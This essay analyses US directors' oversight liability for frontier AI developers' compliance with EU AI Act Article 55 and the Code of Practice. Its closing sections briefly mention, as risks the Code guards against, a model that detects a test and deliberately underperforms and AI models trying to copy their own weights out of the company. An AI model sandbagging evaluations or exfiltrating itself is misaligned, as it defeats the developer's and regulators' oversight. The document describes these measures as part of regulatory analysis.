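Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are incorporated in Delaware, Microsoft in Washington and IBM in New York, according to the covers of their annual reports. OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, is also a Delaware corporation, as is Anthropic, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed to sell shares to the public. xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada corporation. The rocket company SpaceX acquired it on 2 February 2026 and listed its own shares on 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

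The table combines this with the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Developer | Company at the top of the group | State of incorporation | Status under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware (public benefit corporation) | Signed |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | Delaware (public benefit corporation) | Signed |
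| Google | Alphabet | Delaware | Signed |
| Amazon | Amazon.com | Delaware | Signed |
| Meta | Meta Platforms | Delaware | Not signed |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Washington | Signed |
| IBM | IBM | New York | Signed |
| xAI (Nevada when founded) | SpaceX | Texas | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only |

Meta refused to sign the Code, but its directors are subject to the strictest of these bodies of law. The directors of xAI's parent company face the least risk from shareholders, though xAI signed the chapter that covers Article 55. IBM may not yet have Article 55 duties, because most of its published models have been small.

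A company can change its state of incorporation, usually with a shareholder vote. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2025 that Meta was considering a move to Texas. Meta still appeared to be under Delaware law in late 2026, when a plaintiff challenged a change in its share structure in the Court of Chancery, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The change would preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control.

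### Washington and New York

Washington's corporation statute requires Microsoft's directors to act in good faith, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position, and in a way they reasonably believe to be in the company's best interests. A company's articles can exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. The state has little case law on oversight, and its judges often look to Delaware. For example, the Washington Supreme Court adopted Delaware's approach to deciding when a shareholder may sue without first asking the board in *In re F5 Networks* (2009). Microsoft's directors would be wise to act as if *Caremark* applied to them, although a plaintiff would still have to persuade a Washington judge that it does.

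New York courts have punished corporate lawbreaking for longer. Moon cites a 1909 decision that held a director liable for spending company money on bribes connected with the Sunday closing laws. But the state's modern test for suing without first asking the board comes from a 1996 case about the pay of IBM's directors and executives. That test is mostly about transactions that a board approved, so it doesn't fit well when the complaint is that the board did nothing.

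### Nevada

Under section 78.138(7) of Nevada's statutes, a director owes damages only if the plaintiff overcomes a presumption of good faith and proves a breach of duty involving "intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law". A company can choose a stricter standard in its articles, but few would have a reason to. In a 2020 case about the directors of a failed insurer, the Nevada Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must show the director knew the conduct was wrongful.

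Delaware requires bad faith, but since *Marchand* its courts can infer bad faith from a board's failure even to try to monitor a central compliance risk. Moon argues that Nevada's statute does not allow that inference, because a director who never looked has not knowingly violated anything. On his reading, Nevada has abolished the duty of oversight and kept a narrow version of the duty not to break the law deliberately. He also thinks it is unclear whether a Nevada court would punish deliberate lawbreaking that made the company money.

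He probably overstates the gap a little. He acknowledges in a footnote that another scholar, Jens Dammann, has pointed out that Nevada's rule on knowing violations is much like Delaware's in substance. A shareholder could also argue that deliberately refusing to monitor is itself intentional misconduct. Such suits can lead to payouts. In 2019, the casino founder Steve Wynn and insurers agreed to pay $41 million to settle a derivative suit over the handling of sexual misconduct allegations at Wynn Resorts, a Nevada corporation. But that was a settlement, and directors had reportedly known about the allegations. A board that had never asked about Article 55 would be much safer in Nevada than in Delaware.

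It would also be harder to find out what the board had done. Nevada generally gives the right to inspect a company's records only to holders of at least 15% of its stock, and a shareholder who sues for access and loses must pay the company's legal fees. Listed companies can shut off inspection altogether. By contrast, Moon notes that the plaintiffs in the Delaware suit over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes had more than 630,000 pages of company records before they filed. (Delaware narrowed that kind of access in 2025.)

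Among the developers in the table, Nevada law now matters only for xAI's own directors, and xAI's shareholder is SpaceX. Nevada matters more because other boards could move their companies there. The social network X, which later merged with xAI, moved from Delaware to Nevada in 2023, and Moon argues that this made it much harder for shareholders to hold directors accountable for breaches of privacy law. A developer that moved to Nevada would keep the same Article 55 duties, but its shareholders would also find it much harder to hold directors accountable for breaches.

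### Texas and SpaceX

In May 2025, Texas amended its company law to attract corporations from Delaware. Section 21.419 of its Business Organizations Code, which covers listed companies and others that opt in, presumes that directors act in good faith, on an informed basis and "in obedience to the law". A plaintiff must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove a breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. The complaint must also detail the wrongdoing. As in Nevada, directors who knowingly approved a breach of Article 55 could still be liable, if a Texas court counted European law as "law". A claim that they set up no monitoring would probably fail.

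Most SpaceX shareholders could not bring a derivative suit in which to argue this. Section 21.552 lets a listed company require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares before bringing one, and SpaceX's bylaws require the full 3%. Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* puts the required stake at about $53 billion at the public offering price. Deminor makes its money from investor claims, but its arithmetic is right, since 3% of $1.77 trillion is about $53 billion. Fortune (2026), using a lower valuation, concluded that probably only Elon Musk would own enough stock to sue, and he runs the company and would be the most likely defendant.

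Very large fund managers might eventually reach 3%, particularly as index funds buy the shares, but they hardly ever bring derivative suits. The plaintiffs are usually pension funds, as in the Qualcomm and Alphabet cases, and pension funds have far smaller holdings.

A shareholder with 3% would have to sue in the Texas Business Court, a specialised court that opened in 2024. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the bylaws also waive jury trials and class actions, and they provide for arbitration if the courts rule out the Business Court route. Arbitration is normally private and creates no precedent, so the next board would not learn from it what Texas law requires.

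### When the provider is a subsidiary

The AI Act regulates the provider, which in a large group may be a subsidiary. The Commission lists Google and xAI as signatories of the Code of Practice, not their parent companies, Alphabet and SpaceX. An Alphabet shareholder seeking to recover the cost of a European fine would normally sue Alphabet's directors, who could reply that Article 55 does not bind Alphabet. Strine's reference in *Guttman* to the law a company "is obliged to obey" gives that reply some support.

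It would probably fail, though, because the leading oversight cases involved groups like this. In *Stone*, a subsidiary, AmSouth Bank, failed to report suspicious transactions, and shareholders sued the directors of its parent, AmSouth Bancorporation. The Delaware Supreme Court examined how the parent's board monitored the bank's compliance. At Blue Bell, a limited partnership in the group pleaded guilty in 2020 to shipping contaminated products, while the suit was against the directors of the corporation above it. In both cases, the parent's board was still responsible for monitoring the business that broke the law, even though that business was a separate legal entity.

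The parent's board owes the duty because the parent's shareholders bear the loss when a subsidiary pays a fine or loses a market, and because a large parent could otherwise escape the duty of oversight by putting every regulated activity into a subsidiary. The parent's directors don't have to run the subsidiary, but they need a reporting system that covers it, and a board paper saying that "Google handles AI compliance" would be a poor substitute for one.

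Suing the subsidiary's own directors is harder. That claim belongs to the subsidiary, whose only shareholder is usually the parent, so a shareholder of the parent must bring a double derivative suit, acting for the parent, which in turn acts for the subsidiary. The law of the state where the subsidiary is incorporated governs its directors' duties. If xAI is still a Nevada company, a SpaceX shareholder might have to meet the Texas ownership threshold first and then prove a breach under Nevada law.

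The group's structure may also affect the size of the fine. In competition cases, EU law treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one "undertaking" and can base the maximum fine on the whole group's turnover. Article 101 of the AI Act refers instead to the turnover of "providers". The difference in wording matters little for Google, which earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. For SpaceX, it could determine whether revenue from rockets and satellites counts towards a fine for an xAI model. The company would argue that lawmakers chose the narrower word deliberately, and the Commission would probably argue that a group should not be able to shrink its fines by reorganising. No court has ruled on the question.

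SpaceX warned in the filing for its public offering that inquiries into sexualised images made with its AI products could cost it access to some markets, and said that this had happened before. The Jerusalem Post noted that it was unclear whether regulators could exclude all of SpaceX or only its subsidiary, xAI. At least a majority of a company's directors must sign such a filing, so SpaceX's board could not plausibly say later that nobody had told it about regulatory trouble at xAI.

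### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of company that Delaware created in 2013. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026), OpenAI's charter requires its board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding safety and security matters.

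This status adds little to the duty to comply with Article 55, because directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation already may not break the law for profit. Its main effect is to remove an excuse for spending only modestly on safety beyond the legal minimum. Alphabet's directors could justify such modest spending by saying they owed shareholders a return, but OpenAI's directors could not easily do so without contradicting their charter.

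The status also gives directors some protection. CNA reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing documents that its board is safe from liability if it makes informed and disinterested decisions that take account of the three interests. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this gives the company wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. But the protection covers decisions about balancing those interests, and a board that never learned whether the company had evaluated its models made no such decision. A board that knowingly broke the law could not defend itself by saying it had weighed the public benefit.

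Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together hold at least 2% of its stock or stock worth $2 million, whichever is less. A shareholder with a single share can bring an ordinary oversight claim, but must have owned stock at the time of the wrong and must keep it during the suit.

### Who could sue at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Public shareholders have almost no power to replace Anthropic's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of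 the other three directors.

None of this takes away a public shareholder's right to bring a derivative suit. Because Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, someone who bought a single share on the first day of trading could sue over an oversight failure that happened after that date. Only people who held stock at the time of an earlier failure, such as employees and venture investors, could sue over it.

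The structure does make it harder for a plaintiff to get past the board. The plaintiff must show that at least four of the seven directors could not judge the claim impartially. If the suit accused only the founders on the board and the directors elected with their votes, the plaintiff would still have to show this for at least one of the four directors chosen by the trust, and Delaware courts do not assume that directors are biased merely because of who appointed them. An oversight claim against the whole board avoids that problem but needs evidence of bad faith against at least four directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Blue Bell's board had no such committee for food safety, so evidence of bad faith would be harder to find at Anthropic.

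The trust could act faster than a court because it can remove the directors it elected. It is unclear whether the trust would remove them over a compliance failure.

OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. After its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the stock and the power to appoint and remove the directors, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Any of them could in principle bring a derivative suit. Employees and outside investors are the more likely plaintiffs, because nearly the same people sat on the Foundation's board and the company's, and Microsoft has a business relationship to protect. Private companies often ask investors to waive some of their rights to sue or inspect records, but in 2023 the Court of Chancery refused to let a promise not to sue protect directors who had intentionally harmed the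 company. Such a promise would therefore probably not stop a well-founded oversight claim, though waiving inspection rights could make the evidence much harder to get.

Suppose Anthropic and xAI each released a model without the evaluations that Article 55 requires, and the boards of their parent companies had never asked about them. The Commission could fine both providers under the same article. An Anthropic shareholder with one share could ask a Delaware judge to hold the directors responsible, while a shareholder in SpaceX, xAI's parent, would need tens of billions of dollars in stock and proof of something close to deliberate lawbreaking. Moon proposes that public authorities compensate for such differences by more closely scrutinizing companies incorporated where shareholders cannot easily sue. The AI Office could do that under current law by asking SpaceX and xAI earlier and more often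 for the kind of evidence that Anthropic's directors already have a personal reason to demand.

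## Whether EU compliance is central enough to need the board's own attention

Directors of a large company meet perhaps eight times a year, so they have to leave most of the company's thousands of legal obligations to managers, and Delaware courts let them. The exception is a central compliance risk, such as food safety at Blue Bell, where a court can treat a board's failure to make any effort to oversee it as evidence of bad faith. A shareholder suing an AI developer's directors over Article 55 would argue that European compliance is such a risk. The directors would reply that it was one of many matters they had sensibly left to the legal department.

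### The McDonald's decisions

The fullest account of the distinction comes from a shareholder suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's. In November 2019 the board dismissed the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a prohibited relationship with an employee, and the head of human resources, David Fairhurst, who had already received a final warning for harassing staff. Shareholders sued both men and the directors, and Vice Chancellor Travis Laster wrote two opinions in early 2023.

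In January, Laster let the claim against Fairhurst, an officer, go ahead in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). According to Lew and colleagues, this was the first time the court had expressly held that officers, as well as directors, owe the duty of oversight. On that view, an AI developer's general counsel, or whoever runs its safety work, owes the duty too. The authority is a little shaky, because on 1 March Laster dismissed the whole suit, holding that the shareholders could not bypass the board. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) thought this raised questions about the January opinion's weight as precedent.

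Laster's second opinion, also dated 1 March, deals with the directors. Lawyers on both sides of oversight cases had come to rely on the phrase "mission critical" from *Marchand*. Laster, writing for the Delaware Court of Chancery, pointed out that the Delaware Supreme Court had used it only once, to explain why food safety was a central compliance risk for Blue Bell. The test is whether the risk is central, and a risk can be central without being mission critical. For risks that are not central, Laster wrote, "Time and attention are precious commodities", and directors have to choose. If they decide in good faith how much monitoring a risk deserves, the business judgment rule will usually protect the decision, even if they choose no monitoring at all.

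The distinction matters less once a warning has reached the board. Directors must respond to any evidence that the company is suffering harm or soon will, however minor the subject had seemed. The importance of the risk then affects only how readily a judge will infer bad faith from a weak response. McDonald's directors won because they had responded. By the end of 2018 they had seen two rounds of employee complaints to a federal agency, a strike in ten cities and a senator's letter, and had learned that the head of human resources had himself harassed two people. During 2019 a board committee held a special meeting on harassment, and management introduced new training, a new policy and a hotline. Complaints continued, but Laster held that directors have to make a good-faith effort and cannot guarantee success.

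His remarks on central risks are guidance, not a holding. The shareholders had accused the directors of ignoring warnings, not of lacking a reporting system, so he did not need to decide which risks were central. He still said that harassment would qualify, because employees produce the company's value and keeping them safe is therefore essential. That reasoning would make employment law central at almost every company, and it is hard to see why a law on the safety of AI models would be less central at a company that sells them. But if every important subject is central, directors still have far more to monitor than they have time for.

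### When a European duty is central

Enriques and colleagues, writing about the European supply-chain directive, doubt that anyone can say in general whether such a duty is central, because it may be critical for one company and marginal for another. They identify three circumstances in which an American company's directors should expect a court to find it central.

Sometimes a company's business makes the importance of the duty obvious. European governments can take breaches of the directive into account when awarding contracts, so compliance is critical for a company that depends on those contracts. Article 55 has no procurement penalty, but the Commission's power to restrict a model is at least as serious for a company that sells little else. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models, so they cannot ignore a law on model safety, just as Blue Bell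 could not ignore one on food safety. The comparison is imperfect, because all of Blue Bell's sales depended on safe ice cream, while only a developer's European sales depend on Article 55.

A court may also rely on the company's own account of its risks. Laster wrote that he did not have to infer that harassment was a mission-critical risk at McDonald's, because "The Company said it." Enriques and colleagues treat this as a lesson about corporate disclosures, and the opinion does quote some of the company's public boasts about its workplaces. But Laster's statement rests on an internal update on the company's main risks, which the board received in September 2019. The update placed "Respectful Workplace" in the second tier, which McDonald's used for risks that could rise to the first tier, where it put risks including those critical to its mission. Laster's reading was generous to the shareholders,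 since McDonald's had said only that the risk might become critical.

This potentially makes the risk register an AI developer gives its board more important than anything in its prospectus. Even after Delaware's 2025 amendments, a shareholder with a proper purpose can ask for materials that the board received. If the register ranks European AI regulation near the top, the directors will have trouble arguing that it was peripheral. Leaving it off the register would not protect them either. Meta publicly refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, so omitting the AI Act from its register would raise the question of who decided to do so and why.

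The remaining circumstance is that a breach would do too much damage for a board to ignore, even if neither the business nor the company's documents make the risk obvious. Enriques and colleagues give the example of American customs bans on goods made with forced labour: once one company has its goods banned, its competitors should realise they could be next. AI developers have had a similar warning, though from the US government. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models.

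That episode concerned exports, not safety evaluations, and the Commission may be far more reluctant to interrupt sales. But no board of a leading developer can now say it couldn't have imagined a regulator cutting off a flagship model. The restriction was aimed at some customers but ended up affecting all of them, so a developer that expects a European order to affect only its European sales should check whether it could keep selling everywhere else.

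### What developers tell investors

Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 is the most useful recent filing, because the company had to describe its whole business to the public for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company devoted more than 90 pages to risk factors and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI that people misuse or allow too much autonomy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports two warnings that are more relevant here. Anthropic said that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand, business and finances, and that rapidly changing AI laws across jurisdictions made it uncertain how it could develop and sell its models.

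Anthropic told investors that poor management of safety risks could damage the company. A shareholder's lawyer would connect that warning to Article 55, which is a law about managing safety risks.

The defence can reasonably answer that risk factors cover nearly everything. Companies write them partly to protect themselves against investors who later complain that they weren't warned. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate. Anthropic's list also includes Taiwanese chip supply, access to water and changing attitudes to data centres. If a judge treated every item as a central compliance risk, the board would have little time to run the company. The internal ranking in *McDonald's* was better evidence because it put the risks in order.

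Public filings are stronger evidence of what directors knew. Enriques and colleagues discuss a 2020 case about the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, whose annual report had mentioned a federal subpoena. Because the directors had signed the report, the court inferred that they knew of the problem behind the subpoena. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors could hardly claim not to know that AI laws might affect the business.

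Alphabet and Meta mention the AI Act in their annual reports, but alongside many other laws on competition, privacy, copyright and online content. Meta has been much more specific about the Digital Markets Act, a European law on the market power of the largest platforms. In 2025 it told investors that changes the Commission might demand to its advertising could significantly reduce its European revenue. SpaceX also went beyond a general remark about changing AI laws, warning that it could lose access to some markets over sexualised images. The difference between general and specific warnings would help a court judge which European rules a company considered dangerous, though a company might also be vague because nobody had worked out its exposure.

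### How much the company depends on Europe

Moon uses a narrower test. As Enriques and colleagues describe it, his 2024 essay considers how much European operations matter to "the financial viability of a Delaware corporation". In his 2026 follow-up, Moon writes that liability is most plausible when a failure involves the core of the business, and that European compliance is peripheral for some companies. He thinks the narrowed supply-chain directive is less likely to apply to companies for which it is peripheral.

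The AI Act has no such filter. A developer could train a model above the computation threshold, offer it to a few customers in the Union, and owe the same duties as Google. Schilling de Carvalho noted that the draft directive also did not consider what proportion of its revenue a company earned in Europe, and asked whether a closer link to Europe would make a finding of "mission critical" more likely. It probably would. If a developer earns 1% of its revenue in the Union, its directors can reasonably argue that compliance there is a matter for managers, although the company must still comply.

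The large developers are well above that. In 2024, Alphabet earned about 29% of its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Meta earned about 23% in Europe, and has put the share from the European Economic Area and Switzerland, a closer match to the AI Act's territory, at 16%. There is less public evidence for Anthropic. In November 2025 it called Europe, the Middle East and Africa its fastest-growing region, with annualised revenue up more than ninefold in a year, according to CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich*. That growth could have started from a very small base, so it doesn't show how much the company depends on the region.

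Taken literally, the viability test might exempt nearly every developer. Zvi puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with about $131 billion on hand. If Europe supplied a fifth of that revenue, six months without European sales would cost about $6.7 billion, or roughly 5% of that reserve, which would hurt Anthropic but not threaten its survival.

The calculation somewhat overstates Anthropic's resilience, because its costs would not fall with its sales. Hindustan Times reports that, under its agreements with SpaceX, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month for computing from December 2026, nearly as much as its assumed European revenue for a whole quarter. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned that slower growth could strain its liquidity, since customers mostly pay for what they use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A smaller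 developer with similar commitments and less cash could fail the viability test much sooner.

Even so, viability seems too demanding as a general standard. Laster thought harassment was mission critical at McDonald's, though it did not threaten to bankrupt the company. Elsewhere Moon himself requires only significant operations abroad, which is a much lower bar. A Delaware judge is more likely to ask whether losing the European market would do serious and lasting damage to the business. Growth would matter as well as current revenue, because a young company's valuation depends heavily on markets it has only begun to enter.

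### Fines and lost sales

Suppose a company has an annual worldwide turnover of €50 billion, including €10 billion from the EU. Its maximum fine under Article 101 would be 3% of worldwide turnover, or €1.5 billion. Six months without EU sales would cost it €5 billion in revenue.

The six-month interruption would reduce profit by less than the lost revenue, because the company would save whatever it normally spends on serving those customers. The lost profit would equal the maximum fine if the company keeps 30 cents of each euro of sales after the costs it can avoid (30% of €5 billion is €1.5 billion). Above that margin, the interruption costs more than the fine. A developer that has committed to paying for computing years in advance can avoid relatively little of its spending, so its margin is likely to be above 30%.

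If the company is large enough for the 3% limit to apply, the comparison depends only on Europe's share of its revenue. Dividing 0.36 by that share gives the number of months of European revenue that equal the maximum fine. This is 1.8 months at a 20% share and a little over seven at 5%. A board that has considered only the 3% fine may therefore have overlooked a larger exposure, the loss of European revenue, especially if Europe is a big market for the company.

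The Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. Alphabet's revenue was about $403 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12.1 billion. Meta's revenue was about $201 billion, so its maximum would be about $6 billion. A fine on Anthropic in 2027 would be based on the whole of 2026. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of that year and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which already implies a maximum of about $1 billion.

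Maximum fines are a poor guide to actual fines. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, less than 2% of the maximum. The Commission has yet to show how it will set fines under Article 101, and a company that cooperates could reasonably expect to pay far less than 3% of its turnover. A director may take this into account when deciding how much attention a risk deserves, but under *Massey* the prospect of a small fine is no defence for deciding to break the law.

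### The diversified company

Suppose only a tenth of the imaginary company's European revenue depends on its AI models, and the rest comes from other businesses, such as advertising. Withdrawing the models for six months would cost €500 million in revenue instead of €5 billion. The maximum fine would still be €1.5 billion, because the Commission calculates it on total turnover. The diversified company's worst-case exposure is therefore €2 billion, or 4% of its annual turnover, compared with €6.5 billion, or 13%, for the company that sells only models.

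Its directors can reasonably argue that the AI Act is one regulation among many. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, the Digital Services Act (on illegal content and other risks on online platforms) up to 6%, and the General Data Protection Regulation up to 4%. Article 101 of the AI Act allows up to 3%, the lowest of the four. A board that spends its limited time on the laws with the largest penalties and the longest record of enforcement is making the kind of choice that Laster said the business judgment rule protects. Enriques and colleagues accept that nobody can expect a multinational's directors to discuss compliance with every foreign requirement.

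They could also cite *Pettry v. Smith* (2021), a suit over FedEx's illegal deliveries of cigarettes. In a footnote in *McDonald's*, the Delaware Court of Chancery distinguished *Pettry*, reasoning that those shipments were immaterial to FedEx's business. Amazon's directors might argue that its own models are also immaterial, since most of its revenue comes from retail and renting out computers.

The AmerisourceBergen case is awkward for the directors. The offending subsidiary, which repackaged cancer drugs in syringes, was a tiny part of a group with sales of more than $100 billion a year, but the court still treated compliance with drug safety law as mission critical. The directors would answer that the whole group handled drugs, so a lapse in one subsidiary was relevant to the main business. The more an AI developer's products rely on its models, the less that answer helps its directors.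 Alphabet has built its Gemini models into its search engine and cloud services, so a European order to withdraw one could disrupt the products that earn most of its money, even if few customers pay for Gemini by name. SpaceX is in a different position because it also earns revenue from rockets, satellites and the computing it rents to Anthropic, and its directors are subject to Texas law anyway.

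The answer may depend largely on how a court describes the risk. In Blue Bell, the court referred to food safety rather than any particular federal rule. Meta's directors could plausibly call "compliance with Article 55" peripheral, but not "the safety of the AI we release to billions of people". Under that broader description, European law is one of the main laws addressing a risk that the directors already have to monitor. The broader description seems more natural, and it also gives directors more freedom. A board that regularly receives serious reports on model safety, including whether the company is meeting its legal duties, would probably be legally safe even if it had never held a meeting specifically about the AI Act.

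It would be a mistake for the board of a company that sells only frontier models to argue that European compliance is peripheral. Directors of a diversified company could reasonably argue this, but they would be relying on a judge to agree with them several years later, after something had gone wrong. Alphabet has already promised in its antitrust settlement to set up a board committee on risk and compliance, and adding Article 55 to that committee's agenda would take a few hours a year.

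## What Article 55 and the Code require, and what must reach the board

Article 55 sets out four duties in about 120 words. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that lawmakers left those duties unchanged in July 2026. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues takes ten commitments and 40 pages to describe one accepted way of meeting them.

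Only the Act binds every provider, so directors need to know whether a task comes from the Act or from the Code. The Code cites Article 55(1) as a whole beside each commitment without linking the commitment to particular duties, but the subject matter usually makes the link clear.

### Evaluating the model

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to "perform model evaluation" with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It doesn't specify which tests to run, how long they should take or who should run them.

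Commitment 3 of the Code and a technical appendix supply much of this detail. Signatories test what a model can do and what it tends to do, and some testing has to be open-ended, to find behaviour nobody thought to look for. They must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the model's abilities, and guard against a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms. The appendix suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. A director with no technical background can check whether evaluators had that long, which is useful because testing time is an obvious thing to cut when a release date approaches.

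The Code also requires independent external evaluators. The Act is less strict. Its *Recital 114*, which officially explains these duties, mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that good internal testing is enough. A signatory can go without external evaluators only if the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, judging by benchmark scores, risk scenarios and known differences between the two, or if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. An early search could be a public call lasting 20 business days. If the search fails, the signatory must treat the missing check as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

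The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet that definition, so directors should ask about fees as well as credentials.

### Assessing and mitigating risk

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including those from a model's development. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run, the main training stage, which gives the model its general abilities. The duty can therefore cover a model that no customer has seen.

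Most of the Code spells out this duty. Under Commitment 1, a signatory writes a Framework that sets out how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. A Framework is confirmed once it has the approvals required by the signatory's own governance procedures, so the signatory decides whether its directors approve the Framework or see it at all.

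The signatory must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months, counting from the model's release, and sooner if it has reason to believe that the Framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. The reassessment must cover both problems and list each instance of non-adherence since the last assessment, with the reasons. That list is probably the most valuable document the Code produces for a board. The reassessment must also include a plan to fix anything that could cause further lapses.

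Commitments 2 to 4 cover the decision to go ahead with a model. The signatory identifies the risks, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with acceptance criteria that it wrote itself. It must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier its models have reached. It must leave a safety margin as well. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed until it has added protections under Commitment 5, such as filters or restricted access, and assessed the model again.

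Each signatory sets its own criteria, so two could follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about similar models. Directors who are told only that a risk is "acceptable" therefore learn very little.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, is the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code. It sets three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code lets signatories use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks it names, which include harmful manipulation. OpenAI's position has a reasonable scientific basis, because nobody has a good laboratory test for mass persuasion, and the unredacted version may contain more. A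 director should still want a written explanation of why OpenAI treats manipulation differently.

Under Commitment 7, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. The report contains the evaluation results, the reasons for accepting the risk, the conditions under which those reasons would stop holding, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. The signatory can deliver it up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version. For its most capable models, the signatory must update the report at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed.

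Signatories must keep assessing a model after its release. They have to monitor how people use it and give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems expressly excludes incidents under Article 55. The Code's deadlines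 are therefore the most precise official indication of what "undue delay" means for the most capable models.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
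| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, or suspects so with reasonable likelihood. The Code uses "business days" elsewhere but plain "days" here, so companies should assume that weekends count. While an incident is unresolved, the company must report again at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. The root-cause analysis can wait until after the initial report, and early reports can have gaps as long as the company records what is missing.

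The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches goes beyond the Act's definition of a serious incident. A non-signatory could argue that the theft of its model's weights is not a serious incident until somebody uses them to cause harm. That argument would be uncomfortable to make, because the same regulator enforces the duty to keep the model secure.

The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but says it is unclear whether that principle will hold in practice. Directors still have good reason to know what a report contains, because it would be a dated record of what the company knew.

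### Securing the model

Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under Commitment 6, a signatory specifies what "adequate" means by writing a Security Goal, which identifies the attackers it intends to withstand. The attackers must include outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must also include insiders, which under the Code include AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company.

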